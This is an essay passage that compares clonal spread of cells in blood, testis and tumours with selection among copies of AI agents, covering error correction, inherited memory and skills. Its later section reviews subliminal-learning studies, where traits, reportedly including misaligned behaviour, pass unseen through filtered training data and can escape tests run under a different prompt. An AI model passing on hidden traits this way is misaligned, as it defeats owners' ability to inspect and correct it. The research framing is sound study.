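The first evidence came from healthy women. Early in development, each cell in a female embryo shuts down one of its two X chromosomes, and its descendants keep the same one shut down. Blood that comes from many stem cells should therefore contain cells of both types. *Roles of JAK2 in Aging, Inflammation, Hematopoiesis and Malignant Transformation* reports that researchers found this mixture becomes lopsided with age, which suggested that fewer lineages were producing more of the blood. In some women with lopsided blood, they then found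 TET2 gene mutations that also occur in blood cancers.

Larger studies looked for such mutations directly. In work summarised in *Regulators of clonal hematopoiesis and physiological consequences of this condition*, Jaiswal, Genovese and their colleagues sequenced the protein-coding DNA in blood from more than 29,000 people without blood cancer. Clones with driver mutations became more common with age, and people with such clones were more likely to die during follow-up. A study that sequenced whole genomes from 11,262 Icelanders also found higher mortality.

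Clonal haematopoiesis makes blood cancer more likely, but blood cancer is too rare to explain the extra deaths, and Jaiswal's group could attribute only one death in their study to it. Heart disease is a more likely explanation. Regan, Kwee and colleagues (2026) found in *Clonal hematopoiesis associates with prevalent and incident cardiometabolic disease* that the clones were associated with both existing and new heart and metabolic disease among patients who had a cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart.

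These are associations, and illness might also help the clones grow. Jakobsen, Turkalj and colleagues (2024), in *Selective advantage of mutant stem cells in human clonal hematopoiesis*, linked the mutant stem cells' advantage to a weaker response to inflammation and ageing. If inflammation holds back normal stem cells more than mutant ones, an inflammatory disease could make a person's clones larger. The link to early death is strong enough to count this as probably harmful spread, but it is still unclear how much of the harm the clones cause.

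It's also less clear that these cells work normally. The mutations are associated with a shift towards myeloid cells, a group of blood cells that includes several types of immune cell. Each cell may do its job while the proportions of cell types are wrong, and a check for obvious changes in the blood could miss this.

### Stem cells that produce sperm

A man's sperm come from stem cells in the testis that keep dividing throughout his adult life. Usually one of the two cells from each division remains a stem cell and the other goes on to produce sperm, so the number of stem cells stays about the same. *New insights into the generation and role of de novo mutations* explains that certain mutations seem to slightly raise the proportion of divisions that produce two stem cells. The mutant lineage then displaces its neighbours, much as NOTCH1 clones do in the oesophagus, and it still produces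 sperm.

Anne Goriely and Andrew Wilkie, geneticists at Oxford, and their colleagues call this "selfish spermatogonial selection". In *Selfish mutations dysregulating RAS-MAPK signaling are pervasive in aged human testes* (Maher, Ralph and colleagues, 2018), they use it to explain why several serious disorders arise so often in children of unaffected parents, and more often when the father is older. These include achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, and Apert syndrome, in which the skull bones join too early and the fingers and toes are fused.

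Nearly every case of Apert syndrome comes from a new mutation at one of two sites in the gene FGFR2. These sites may mutate unusually often, or they may mutate at a normal rate and the mutated stem cells may then multiply. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can divide a testis into pieces and measure how common the mutation is in each. The mutation should be widely scattered if the sites mutate often, and concentrated in patches if the mutated cells multiply. *The Molecular Anatomy of Spontaneous Germline Mutations in Human Testes* reports that a high mutation rate couldn't account for the pattern in normal testes (*p* < 10<sup>−6</sup>). In *New evidence for positive selection helps explain the paternal age effect*, Shinde, Elmer and colleagues (2013) mapped the achondroplasia mutation in the same way, across 192 pieces of a testis from an unaffected 80-year-old man.

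Those studies each followed a known mutation. Neville, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline*, searched much more widely, in 81 semen samples from men aged 24 to 75. Their method reads both strands of each DNA molecule to distinguish real mutations, which appear on both strands, from laboratory errors, which usually affect only one. They needed this precision because 99.5% of the mutations appeared in just one molecule in a sample.

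The researchers found 40 genes under selection, 31 of them newly identified. Across all genes, dN/dS was only 1.07, so about 6.5% of the protein-changing mutations gave the stem cells an advantage. But many of those mutations cause disease. The table gives the estimated share of a man's sperm that carries each kind of mutation.

| Sperm with | Age 30 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|
| a known driver mutation | 0.5% | 2.6% |
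| a likely disease-causing mutation, expected without selection | 0.73% | 1.6% |
| a likely disease-causing mutation, observed | 2% | 4.5% |

Known driver mutations explain only part of the gap between the last two rows. Averaged over all the men, 3.3% of sperm carried a likely disease-causing mutation. Neville and colleagues expected 1.2 percentage points of that from mutation alone and traced another 1.1 to known drivers. They suspect that unidentified driver genes account for the remaining 1.0.

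The mutant stem cells still make working sperm, since a child with Apert syndrome exists only because a sperm with the mutation fertilised an egg. Some other mutations on the list may prevent fertilisation or end a pregnancy. For that reason, and because most fathers are younger than the men in the study, the share of affected births should be lower than the share of affected sperm.

Mutations of this kind usually do the father little or no harm. They also occur in spermatocytic seminoma, a tumour of the testis, but *Selfish Spermatogonial Selection* describes this tumour as rare. The mutations mainly harm the children. Evidence of harm also appears in the population, where 27 of the 31 newly identified genes have fewer disabling mutations than chance predicts. Neville and colleagues conclude that selection favours these mutations in the testis and removes them over later generations.

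The process doesn't require an unusual father either. *Mutation timing, accumulation, and selection in the male germline shape inheritance risk* examined 127 sperm samples from fathers of affected children. Known driver mutations were present in about 0.35% of their sperm at age 30 and 2.0% at age 60, close to the rates in other men.

### Spread and harm

A lineage spreads when its share of the cells grows, which may or may not harm the organism or its children. The spread of Myc-rich cells in the fly wing was harmless, and NOTCH1 clones in the mouse oesophagus were helpful when they displaced tumours. The blood clones are probably harmful, and the testis clones clearly are.

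Checking that each cell works normally can't show which spreading clones are dangerous. In the oesophagus, NOTCH1 and TP53 clones grow side by side in tissue that looks healthy, but NOTCH1 clones seem to slow cancer, while TP53 clones give rise to most oesophageal cancers. To tell them apart, researchers had to look at which cells a clone displaced, whether the total number of cells stayed the same, and what the mutation did later or elsewhere in the body.

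The testis is the nearest parallel to a population of obedient AI copies. Its stem cells keep producing working sperm while selection favours those that leave more stem cells, and the resulting harm appears where it doesn't affect that selection. In the invented software company, a similar case would be a coding template that other agents start more often because it splits every job into many small pieces. Each copy writes sound code, but the testing department has to check far more pieces and its costs rise. As in the testis, the same inherited feature would both increase copying and cause the harm.

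The parallel has limits. A father's mutant stem cells do little harm to his own body, while the company pays for both its coders and its testers, so it has a better chance of noticing a problem. The testis clones also stay small. Neville and colleagues estimate that 1% to 3% of sperm in middle-aged and older men carry known driver mutations, compared with 30% to 50% of cells in tissues such as skin and oesophagus. They suggest that a low mutation rate and the testis's narrow tubes limit the clones' growth.

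A runaway process like the one in the strong claim would have to spread widely and do serious harm. NOTCH1 clones can take over most of a tissue, but they seem to do little damage. The testis clones do serious damage but remain a small minority. Blood clones come closest to doing both. A single clone can grow large in some people, but the evidence that it harms them is still mostly statistical.

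## Is cancer really a conflict between the cell and the organism?

Biologists often explain harmful clones as a conflict between two levels of selection. Selection among cells in a body favours the lineages that leave the most cells, while selection among organisms favours bodies that restrain those lineages, because an animal that dies young leaves fewer offspring. Selection that acts at once on units and on the groups they form is called multilevel selection, and cancer is one of its most familiar examples.

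This is why Aktipis and colleagues call cancer cells cheats and stress that the body has to suppress them. *Principles of cooperation across systems* argues that every large cooperative group, even one whose members are almost identical, needs several overlapping layers of checks. If that's right, a company whose agents all run on the same model would need them too.

The organism's half of this account is well supported, and the dispute is about the cell's half. Cancer can come early enough in life to affect reproduction. Based on figures for 2017 to 2019, 5.9% of American women and 3.5% of American men develop cancer before the age of 50 (Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2025, *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*). Later cancers can matter too, because parents and grandparents help their descendants survive long after they have stopped having children.

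### The dead-end argument

A cancer cell may leave billions of descendants, but normally they all die with the patient. For this reason Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, denied that the spread of a cancer inside a body is natural selection in his theory's strict sense. The theory counts only reproductive value, which is the contribution that a class of cells or individuals makes to the genes of the distant future. The germline (sperm, eggs and the cells that produce them) has all of it, so the rest of the body, called the soma, has none, and neither do the cancers that start there.

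The mathematics is in a later letter to a philosophy journal, Gardner (2024), in *Multilevel Selection and Cancer*. George Price showed in 1972 that the effect of selection on a heritable trait splits into a part between groups and a part within groups, and that the two simply add up. Gardner treats organisms as the groups and cells as their members, then weights each class of cell by its reproductive value. In simplified notation,

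$$\Delta = (1-\varepsilon)\,(B_{\text{germ}} + W_{\text{germ}}) + \varepsilon\,(B_{\text{soma}} + W_{\text{soma}})$$

Δ is the change that selection causes in the trait's average across the population. Each *B* measures selection between organisms, and each *W* measures selection among the cells inside them. ε is the soma's share of reproductive value. If ε is one in a billion and selection among body cells is a thousand times as strong as selection between organisms, selection among body cells adds only about a millionth as much to Δ. If ε is zero, it adds nothing.

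However well a tumour's cells do, they don't make the next generation more prone to cancer. Gardner borrows the comedian Norm Macdonald's joke that dying of cancer is "a draw" rather than a loss, because the cancer dies at the same moment as you do.

The formula does allow for a real conflict in the term *W*<sub>germ</sub>, which covers selection among germline cells within one body. These cells include the mutant stem cells of the testis, whose success changes what children inherit. By Gardner's standard, the mutations behind Apert syndrome are a better example of conflict between levels than almost any tumour.

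Max Shpak and Jie Lu also argued in 2016 that cancer isn't a true case of multilevel selection. Okasha (2021) writes in *Cancer and the Levels of Selection* that these critics also conclude that cancer cells aren't cheats, and that it is misleading to compare a body's defences against cancer with the ways social groups enforce cooperation.

In a honeybee colony, a few workers develop ovaries and lay eggs. Laplane and colleagues describe how nestmates attack these workers and eat the eggs, which biologists call policing. An egg that survived could grow into a male and carry the worker's genes into later generations, so laying can benefit the worker, and policing removes that benefit. A tumour cell has no such benefit to lose, so the body's defences against it are closer to maintenance than to policing.

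Whether a cancer cell is a cheat depends on how we measure fitness. Aktipis and colleagues count a cell's descendants inside the body, where a tumour cell gains a great deal. Gardner counts contributions to the distant future, where it gains nothing. I don't think either measure is wrong, since the first helps predict which cells will fill a tumour and the second helps predict whether a species will become more prone to tumours.

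### Okasha's appeal to the origin of multicellular life

Samir Okasha, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, thinks the dead-end argument is powerful but not decisive. His reply to Gardner restates three doubts. First, some multilevel selection doesn't involve genes, so a purely genetic theory may be the wrong test of what counts as multilevel selection. Second, the argument seems to rule out the standard account of tumours, in which variant cell lineages compete inside one patient. Third, it seems to apply to most species, which die out without leaving a daughter species. The lineages of organisms within them are dead ends too, yet selection clearly acted on them while they lasted.

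In 1987 Leo Buss argued that competition among cell lineages in early multicellular bodies shaped animal development. If Buss is right, cell lineages once benefited from escaping restraint, because before bodies had a separate germline, a fast-growing lineage could end up in the offspring. The defences that now hold cancer back would then have evolved in a real conflict, and a tumour would be a return of that conflict.

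Okasha's other route is the atavism hypothesis, which Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu (2024) review critically. It holds that cancer cells reactivate a set of genes inherited from single-celled or simple multicellular ancestors, so that behaviour that once served free-living cells reappears inside a body.

Both routes depend on unsettled theories about the distant past. Bertolaso and Dieli also warn against jumping between timescales. Even if cells needed multilevel selection to begin cooperating, it doesn't follow that cells in a modern body can easily go back to evolving for themselves. An ancient conflict might explain where the body's defences came from, but today's tumours would still be evolutionary dead ends.

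Growing from a single cell and keeping the germline separate both limit conflict among a body's cells. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multicellularity in animals* that many multicellular organisms still thrive with neither. A flatworm that reproduces by splitting in two passes its body cells directly to its offspring, so a lineage that spreads through the parent can continue in both halves. The argument that cancer is an evolutionary dead end applies to animals like us but may not apply to multicellular life in general.

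In his 2024 letter, Gardner answers the three doubts but doesn't mention the proposal about multicellular life. He now accepts that selection acts among the lineages in a tumour and among the members of a doomed species, and claims only that this selection has no effect on the long-run outcome. He also allows that the soma's reproductive value may be negligible rather than zero, since any tumour has a tiny chance of becoming transmissible or ending up in a laboratory culture. Okasha objects that in 2015 Gardner denied that a tumour's spread was selection "in the strict sense of the genetical theory". Okasha is right about the inconsistency, but Gardner's newer position is better.

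Little disagreement about the biology remains after this exchange. Okasha distinguishes one process in which two levels contribute to a single change from two separate processes that can affect each other, usually on different timescales, and he puts cancer in the second group. Laplane and colleagues, who defend a multilevel view of cancer, agree. Since bodies don't normally pass on cancer cells, selection among organisms alone determines how susceptible a species is. Whether to call this a conflict is largely a choice of words, but the separation between the processes does leave tumour and organism unequally matched, because each tumour has to evolve its own way past defences that evolution has been improving for hundreds of millions of years.

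### How much can a tumour evolve in one lifetime?

Germain (2012) raises a different doubt in *Cancer cells and adaptive explanations*. He accepts that selection acts inside tumours but doesn't think it produces much adaptation there. He relies on Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book on Darwinian populations, which are populations that can evolve by natural selection. A minimal one just about meets Lewontin's three conditions. A paradigmatic one can also produce new and complex adaptations by adding up many small changes. The table shows where Germain thinks cancer cells stand.

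| Feature of the population | Cancer cells compared with healthy body cells |
|---|---|
| Variation | much more |
| Accuracy of inheritance | lower, but enough for selection |
| Smoothness (similar cells have similar fitness) | probably lower |
| Integration (how far the cells depend on one another) | lower, but still reminiscent of an organ |
| Reproductive specialisation (how far a few cells do all the long-term reproducing) | ranges from high in myeloid leukaemia to very low in melanoma |
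| Success due to the cell's own features and not its location | more, but far from complete |

Reproductive specialisation is perhaps the most important of these. In some cancers a small group of stem cells maintains the whole tumour. They divide rarely, and usually produce one new stem cell and one cell whose descendants soon stop dividing. Most of the tumour's cells then leave no lasting descendants even within the tumour, and the stem cells divide too seldom to evolve much. *Cancer stem cells as ‘units of selection’* similarly suggests that a cell's capacity to go on replicating may be critical to what selection acts on. Germain grants that the picture changes if, say, a tenth of the cells are stem cells, or if other cells can turn back into them.

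Integration also limits competition among tumour cells. A cell that makes new blood vessels grow towards the tumour feeds its neighbours as well as itself, so it gains little advantage over the cells it directly competes with.

Germain therefore expects few complex adaptations in tumours, and he finds few. Most of the standard examples need only one mutation. Losing p53 lets a cell avoid self-destruction, and losing a certain surface protein hides the cell from the immune system. These changes work because of machinery that healthy cells already have, which provides most of the explanation.

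In *The evolution of failure*, Lean and Plutynski (2015) reply that an adaptation doesn't have to come from many small steps. Some butterflies owe much of their mimicry to single mutations with large effects. They also think Germain concentrates too much on the individual cell. Suppose a cancer needs three gene products to become malignant. One lineage could collect all three mutations, or three lineages could each supply one product and share it. In the second case, the ability belongs to the tumour as a whole. Tumours even reproduce, in a sense, by founding metastases, and some do so more successfully than others.

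One of Lean and Plutynski's examples is an experiment in which researchers implanted human prostate cells in mice. The cells grew tumours 500 times as large when mixed with fibroblasts from a cancer as when mixed with fibroblasts from a healthy prostate. This is good evidence that a tumour depends on the tissue around it, but it doesn't show that selection among tumours produced the dependence. A reviewer raised much the same objection before publication, and Lean and Plutynski answered that a trait is selected at a given level as long as it currently promotes survival and reproduction there. That seems too generous to me, because a trait can help a group by accident.

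Meeting Germain's challenge would require tumours to found new tumours over many generations, with later ones inheriting what made earlier ones succeed. Laplane and colleagues, including Plutynski, treat this as an open question. Nobody knows how many generations of metastases a typical patient has, or how closely a new metastasis resembles its parent. Metastases tend to sit together on one branch of a cancer's family tree, as expected if selection acts among them, but a single clone that was good at spreading could produce the same pattern.

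A more promising candidate is the colon crypt, which can divide as a whole unit. Selection for crypts that divide too often would produce a mass of crypts, which is what a common kind of benign colon tumour looks like. Laplane and colleagues propose that tumours which keep the structure of their tissue come from selection among such units, while disorganised tumours come from selection among single cells. A tumour contains far fewer crypts than cells, and smaller populations tend to evolve more slowly, which may partly explain why patients with well-structured tumours do better.

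Selection at one level can hold back selection at another within the same tumour. Renal oncocytomas are rare, benign kidney tumours whose cells swell with mutant mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. The excess mitochondria seem to stop the cells from evolving into a cancer.

Germain's conclusion looks right for most tumours, but it's less reassuring than it sounds, because a tumour can kill by making a few simple changes and using many mechanisms the body already has.

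### Lineages that outlive their host

If cancers can't build on earlier success because they die with their host, a lineage that outlives its host should have more room to adapt. A few tumours do this by spreading to new hosts. One spreads between dogs through sex, and another spreads between Tasmanian devils through bites. In both diseases, living tumour cells pass from one animal to another and grow there. A leukaemia of mussels has even crossed into other species.

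Gardner made an exception for the devil tumour from the start. It can survive indefinitely, so it has reproductive value, and he classes it as a separate, parasitic individual rather than a rebellion by the host's own tissue. Transmissible tumours are therefore consistent with the dead-end argument, but they show how much depends on whether a tumour can leave its host. Once it can, killing the host matters to the lineage only if the host dies before the cells have spread to another.

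Lean and Plutynski say that a transmissible cancer can become as independent of its host as a virus. Transmission gives a lineage time to accumulate adaptations, but its survival doesn't show how many it has accumulated, because the original tumour may already have had most of the ones it needed.

Insect colonies limit the spread of cheaters in a similar way. A single queen founds most colonies of the highly social species, so a cheating worker has trouble getting into the next one. The Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, however, has no queens. Its workers lay eggs when young and take up other work as they age, but Laplane and colleagues report a lineage of large workers that does little except lay eggs.

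Cape honeybee workers can produce daughters from unfertilised eggs, so one worker can found a line of near copies of herself without a queen or a mate. Workers from one such lineage invade the colonies of other honeybees and lay their eggs there. The lineage can survive one colony's decline if some of its members reach another. Laplane and colleagues compare these social parasites to the transmissible tumours of dogs and Tasmanian devils, and suggest that close kinship with the host helps both get past its defences. By Gardner's accounting, this lineage has a future, unlike that of an ordinary sterile worker.

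People can also keep a tumour's cells growing long after the patient dies, as they have in laboratories with HeLa cells, which came from a patient's cervical cancer. According to Lean and Plutynski, researchers took decades to find a human cancer line that could keep growing this way. HeLa cells don't have to infect anyone, because researchers find them useful and keep copying them.

### Where a line of AI copies ends

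An AI template is more like HeLa than like the devil tumour, since it lasts for as long as somebody keeps the file. A copy that finishes its task and saves nothing is a dead end, much like a body cell. Suppose that during each job, the software company's coding agents drift towards a version that other agents start 1% more often. If the company discards the changes and begins the next job from the original file, the advantage never gets past 1%. If it saves the new version every time and the gains multiply, the advantage after a hundred jobs is 1.01<sup>100</sup>, or about 2.7-fold. (Whether saved changes would really affect copying in this way depends on what copies inherit.)

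A lineage can also end with its owner. If a company closes, its private templates may disappear, but any it has sold or published can keep running elsewhere. Harm to the first owner then no longer limits a template's spread. Copying a file is enough for a template to outlive its owner, while a tumour needs a rare combination of abilities and luck to outlive its host.

Ending every lineage of agents with its task wouldn't make the agents safe, because ordinary tumours kill people even though their lineages die with the patient. A job that runs for months with thousands of agents could leave enough time for a harmful version to take over. Ending the lineages would, however, prevent the next harmful version from building on the last. Each cancer has to start again from a healthy cell, while the species keeps its improved defences. An owner who saves the most-copied templates gives up that advantage.

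## Where would heritable differences among an owner's copies come from?

Selection requires heritable differences, and copies of the same file have none. The copies will behave differently, because language models generate text partly at random and each copy gets a different job, but later copies inherit these differences only if something saves them. The software company can also check the file before every start, which keeps accidental changes out almost indefinitely. This lack of heritable differences is probably the best reason to doubt that anything like cancer could arise among one owner's agents.

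### Why digital copies might not evolve

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, was answering the claim that selection appears wherever things compete for limited resources and pass on their characteristics. He asked how much selection there would be, and used the simplest form of Price's equation:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

Here *z* is a characteristic, such as the number of pieces a coder splits a job into, and Δ*z̄* is the change in its average from one round to the next. Relative fitness, *w*, is a copy's fitness divided by the population's average. The covariance measures how much *w* and *z* vary together, so it is zero if every copy has the same *z*.

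Suppose half the coders split jobs into four pieces and have a relative fitness of 0.95, while the other half use six pieces and have a relative fitness of 1.05. The average number of pieces then rises by 0.05 per round. If the differences in pieces and in fitness were both a hundred times smaller, the average would rise 10,000 times more slowly, even though splitting and fitness would still be perfectly correlated.

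Companies compete and sometimes create spin-offs, but a spin-off may not resemble its parent for long. If the resemblance fades after four generations, selection can't accumulate changes for more than about four. DNA preserves resemblance for much longer. Yudkowsky puts its error rate at about one error per 100 million bases per generation, which is low enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread over 768 generations and for a second gene that depends on it to follow.

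Nanodevices, hypothetical molecular machines that build copies of themselves, could copy their instructions just as accurately, but Yudkowsky still didn't expect them to evolve. Their designers could encrypt the instructions so that a single wrong bit scrambles everything, and a damaged device would fail instead of founding a new lineage. He worried a little about "prions", construction errors that reproduce themselves even though the instructions are intact. In his example, such an error cuts the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999 seconds. The ratio of altered to normal devices would take about 3,200 years to double, and the devices would run out of material long before then.

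Ordinary software already has similar protection. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With a good 256-bit hash, the chance that a randomly damaged file matches the original's fingerprint is about one in 10<sup>77</sup>. Storage systems can also repair errors. Suppose the company keeps three copies of a file, each bit has an independent chance *p* of flipping during a year, and once a year the system resets every bit to the majority value. A bit ends up wrong only if at least two of its three copies have flipped, which has a probability of

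$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3p^2$$

If *p* is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion. With five copies it is about one in 10<sup>17</sup>.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) apply this idea to whole institutions in *AGI and Lock-In*. They argue that advanced AI could let an institution store complex values digitally, that error correction could preserve those values for a very long time, and that copies in different places would survive large local accidents. Only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would then destabilize the institution.

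For the software company, intelligent action is a very large exception, because its staff and agents change files on purpose every day. Error correction keeps out accidental differences, but it preserves whatever the staff and agents last saved, whether or not it was a good idea. Accurate inheritance is also one of Yudkowsky's own conditions for cumulative selection.

New individuals must also frequently replace a large part of the population. The nanodevices fail this condition because they would stop replacing one another once they had used up their raw material. The company's agents meet it, since they stop when they finish their tasks and thousands of new ones start every morning.

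Yudkowsky's conditions are for evolving complex adaptations, but harm may require much less. A commenter on his post imagined nanobots that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. A single mutation that disabled the circuit in one nanobot could start exponential growth without any complex adaptation. Germain's argument about tumours supports the same conclusion, since a tumour can kill with a few simple changes. The objection is strong against the idea of agents slowly evolving new abilities by accident, but much weaker against the idea of one saved edit having a large effect on copying.

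### How often cells change

A body has no master copy of its genome to check its cells against, so mutations build up. Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2022) measured the rate in *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals* by sequencing 208 intestinal crypts from 56 individuals of 16 mammal species. All the cells in a crypt descend from one stem cell, so the mutations they share are the ones that stem cell had accumulated.

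Human crypts gained about 47 single-letter changes per genome each year, compared with 796 in mouse crypts. The human figure is still uncertain, since *Colibactin-associated mutations in the human colon appear to reflect anatomy*, which covers 125 crypts from 21 people, reports about 24 a year. Even the higher human figure is only about eight changes a year per billion letters of DNA, but by the age of 80 it adds up to almost 3,800 changes in a single lineage.

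Long-lived species collect mutations more slowly. Lifespans in the sample varied about 30-fold, but the number of mutations at the end of life varied only about threefold. This suggests that evolution has kept the rate low in longer-lived animals, although a correlation across species can't establish the reason. Blood fits the pattern less well. Mouse blood stem cells mutate faster per year than human ones, but *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* reports that the human cells still have many more mutations by the end of life.

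No species in the sample has reduced its mutation rate to zero. But a company can nearly eliminate accidental changes to its templates, so lasting differences among its agents would have to come mainly from changes that people or agents save.

### What a new copy can inherit

Shulman, writing about emulations (hypothetical software versions of human minds), notes that copies of one saved version would start with the same loyalties, might diverge through experience, and could agree to be deleted before that happened. Today's agents are similar, except that many now save part of their experience for later copies to use.

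Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* lets agents on the company's hosted service store what they learn in files and share it with one another. Developers can export and edit these files. Agents can also inherit skills, which are reusable written procedures or scripts, and tools from a shared library like the one at Abnormal AI. Deeper changes come from fine-tuning, further training that alters a model's weights. The training data may come from an earlier model.

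| What a copy inherits | How it passes on | What changes it | How well a change lasts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | New copies load the same file, or an orchestrator writes a brief for each subagent | Edits by staff or agents | Exactly in a file, loosely in a rewritten brief | Staff or the orchestrator |
| Saved memory | New copies read stored notes | Agents add notes, and some systems reorganise them | Exactly, until the next rewrite | The agents, or a person who reviews their changes |
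| Shared skills and tools | Many templates load them from one library | Staff or agents revise the library | Exactly, until the next revision | Anyone with permission to edit the library |
| Fine-tuned weights | New copies load the same weight file | Further training | Exactly, until the next training run | Whoever runs the training |
| Data written by earlier models | A new model trains on it | The choice of model, prompts and filters | Anywhere from not at all to almost completely | Whoever chooses the data and training method |

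Whether an advantageous feature spreads depends partly on how reliably successors inherit it. Suppose a feature multiplies a copy's fitness by *m*, and each successor keeps it with probability *r*. While the feature is rare, each round multiplies the ratio of copies with it to copies without it by about *mr*, so the feature spreads only if *mr* is greater than 1.

A coding agent's habit of splitting jobs finely might give it a 10% advantage (*m* = 1.1). If the habit exists only in the briefs that orchestrators rewrite for their subagents, and one rewrite in ten drops it, then *mr* is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 and the habit slowly dies out. If someone saves the habit in a skill file, *r* is almost exactly 1 and it keeps its full advantage. Yudkowsky's point about companies therefore applies to the rewritten briefs but not to the skill file.

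### Traits hidden in training data

An owner can read instructions, memories and skills, but training data can pass on a trait that nobody can see in it, as Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. They never gave the student that instruction, but when they asked for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

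*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that subliminal learning occurred reliably in the 2025 experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for cats, pandas, penguins and phoenixes in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait passed from teacher to student only when the two shared a base model, meaning they had the same weights before either acquired the trait. They supported this with a mathematical argument that, under suitable conditions, training a student on a teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher if both started from the same weights. The output can be unrelated to the trait.

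In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition on small open models. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model, and counted the runs in which the student's preference for the animal was higher than any control's. For those runs, the table also gives the typical rise in the probability that the student names the animal.

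| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer can happen without a shared base model, but it is much more common and usually much stronger with one. The gap was smaller among OLMo models, where transfer occurred in 86% of runs with the same model and 37% of runs with models that had different starting weights and training data. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after training so long that it harmed the student's general language ability. A shared base is probably normal within one company, because a firm that trains its next coding agent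 on the last one's work is likely to start both from the same base.

The training method matters at least as much. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a 4,000 by 4,000 grid of weights, the smallest such correction, of rank 1, has 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student trained with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the student trained by adjusting all the weights.

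The effect can occur without LoRA, so Nief and colleagues now seem to have gone too far when they concluded from similar results that it is an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues found that adjusting all the weights can also pass on the trait, but needs vastly more data, and Tang and colleagues saw transfer in a small Pythia model without LoRA. Nief and colleagues' claim that the effect is fragile is better supported. In one of their tests, a student trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. An owner who tested only under Qwen's usual prompt would have missed the trait.

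Filtering the data more carefully may not help much either. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had used each number at the start of a list. In Pythia, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, so no individual sequence needed to contain a hidden message. In OLMo, it preserved only 5% to 36%.

Most of these tests used harmless preferences, but *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) cites studies in which misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student. None of the experiments on favourite animals tested a trait that affects how often anyone starts a template. They make it plausible that a habit such as splitting jobs finely could pass through unrelated training data, but they don't show that it does.

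### Inheriting what other copies learn

Mutations arise regardless of what a cell needs, whereas people and agents usually change a template for a reason. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* compares the two cases in a mathematical model where a change in the environment makes a different behaviour best. A small share *q*<sub>0</sub> of the population already has that behaviour.

With selection alone, the well-adapted group has to grow until it outnumbers the rest of the population. This takes roughly ln(1/*q*<sub>0</sub>)/Δ generations, where *q*<sub>0</sub> is the group's starting share and Δ is its advantage in average logarithmic growth per generation. Suppose the best policy used to be choosing a certain action half the time, and is now choosing it 70% of the time. Then Δ is about 0.082, and a group that starts as one in a million needs about 170 generations to reach half the population.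 If the new behaviour is absent at the start, it never appears, because the model leaves out mutation.

If individuals can also learn and pass on what they learn, the gap between the population's behaviour and the right behaviour shrinks by a fixed fraction each generation. At 10% per generation, less than a tenth of the gap is left after 22 generations, even if nobody started with the right behaviour. Biologists call the passing on of traits acquired during life Lamarckian inheritance, after the naturalist who thought animals did this.

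Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect evolving AI systems to have this advantage over living things, and also to improve by design, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Some tumour cells do pass on a temporary tolerance to drugs for several generations, but a cell can't examine its own record and design a better version of itself.

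Inherited learning can also weaken selection. In the model, the two groups become more alike as the slower one learns, so selection has less difference to act on. This counts against the cancer comparison, because a company whose agents all learn the same lessons may have very few heritable differences among them. But inherited learning doesn't guarantee safety. If the agents' improvements are judged against the wrong target, more searching will, according to the model, bring them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

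Agents can also pass a change between copies that are already running. Bacteria exchange genes this way, but a mutation in a human tissue normally passes only to a cell's own descendants. Suppose the software company runs 3,000 coders, and one of them discovers a shortcut that gives it a 10% daily copying advantage. If only that coder's descendants inherit the shortcut, it takes about 84 days to reach half of all coders. If the coder writes the shortcut into a memory that every coder reads, they could all have it the next morning, even if the first coder leaves few or no successors.

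A single memory for the whole company spreads a change quickly but also removes differences between templates. If each team's agents share a separate memory, agents on different teams can diverge and stay different, which gives selection more variation to act on.

### How much variation an owner allows

An owner can largely choose how many heritable differences its agents have. If a company runs all its agents from one checked template, with no saved memory and no retraining, they have almost none. Developers now add differences when they keep separate versions of a template for different customers, let agents write to memories that later copies read, or fine-tune models on the output of earlier ones. Some researchers also let agents rewrite their own code.

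Anthropic has automated part of this process with a feature called "dreaming", which reviews agents' past sessions on a schedule, looks for recurring mistakes and for ways of working that the agents have converged on, and reorganises their memories accordingly (*New in Claude Managed Agents*). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that users can decide how often it runs and whether it updates the memory automatically or waits for a person to approve the changes.

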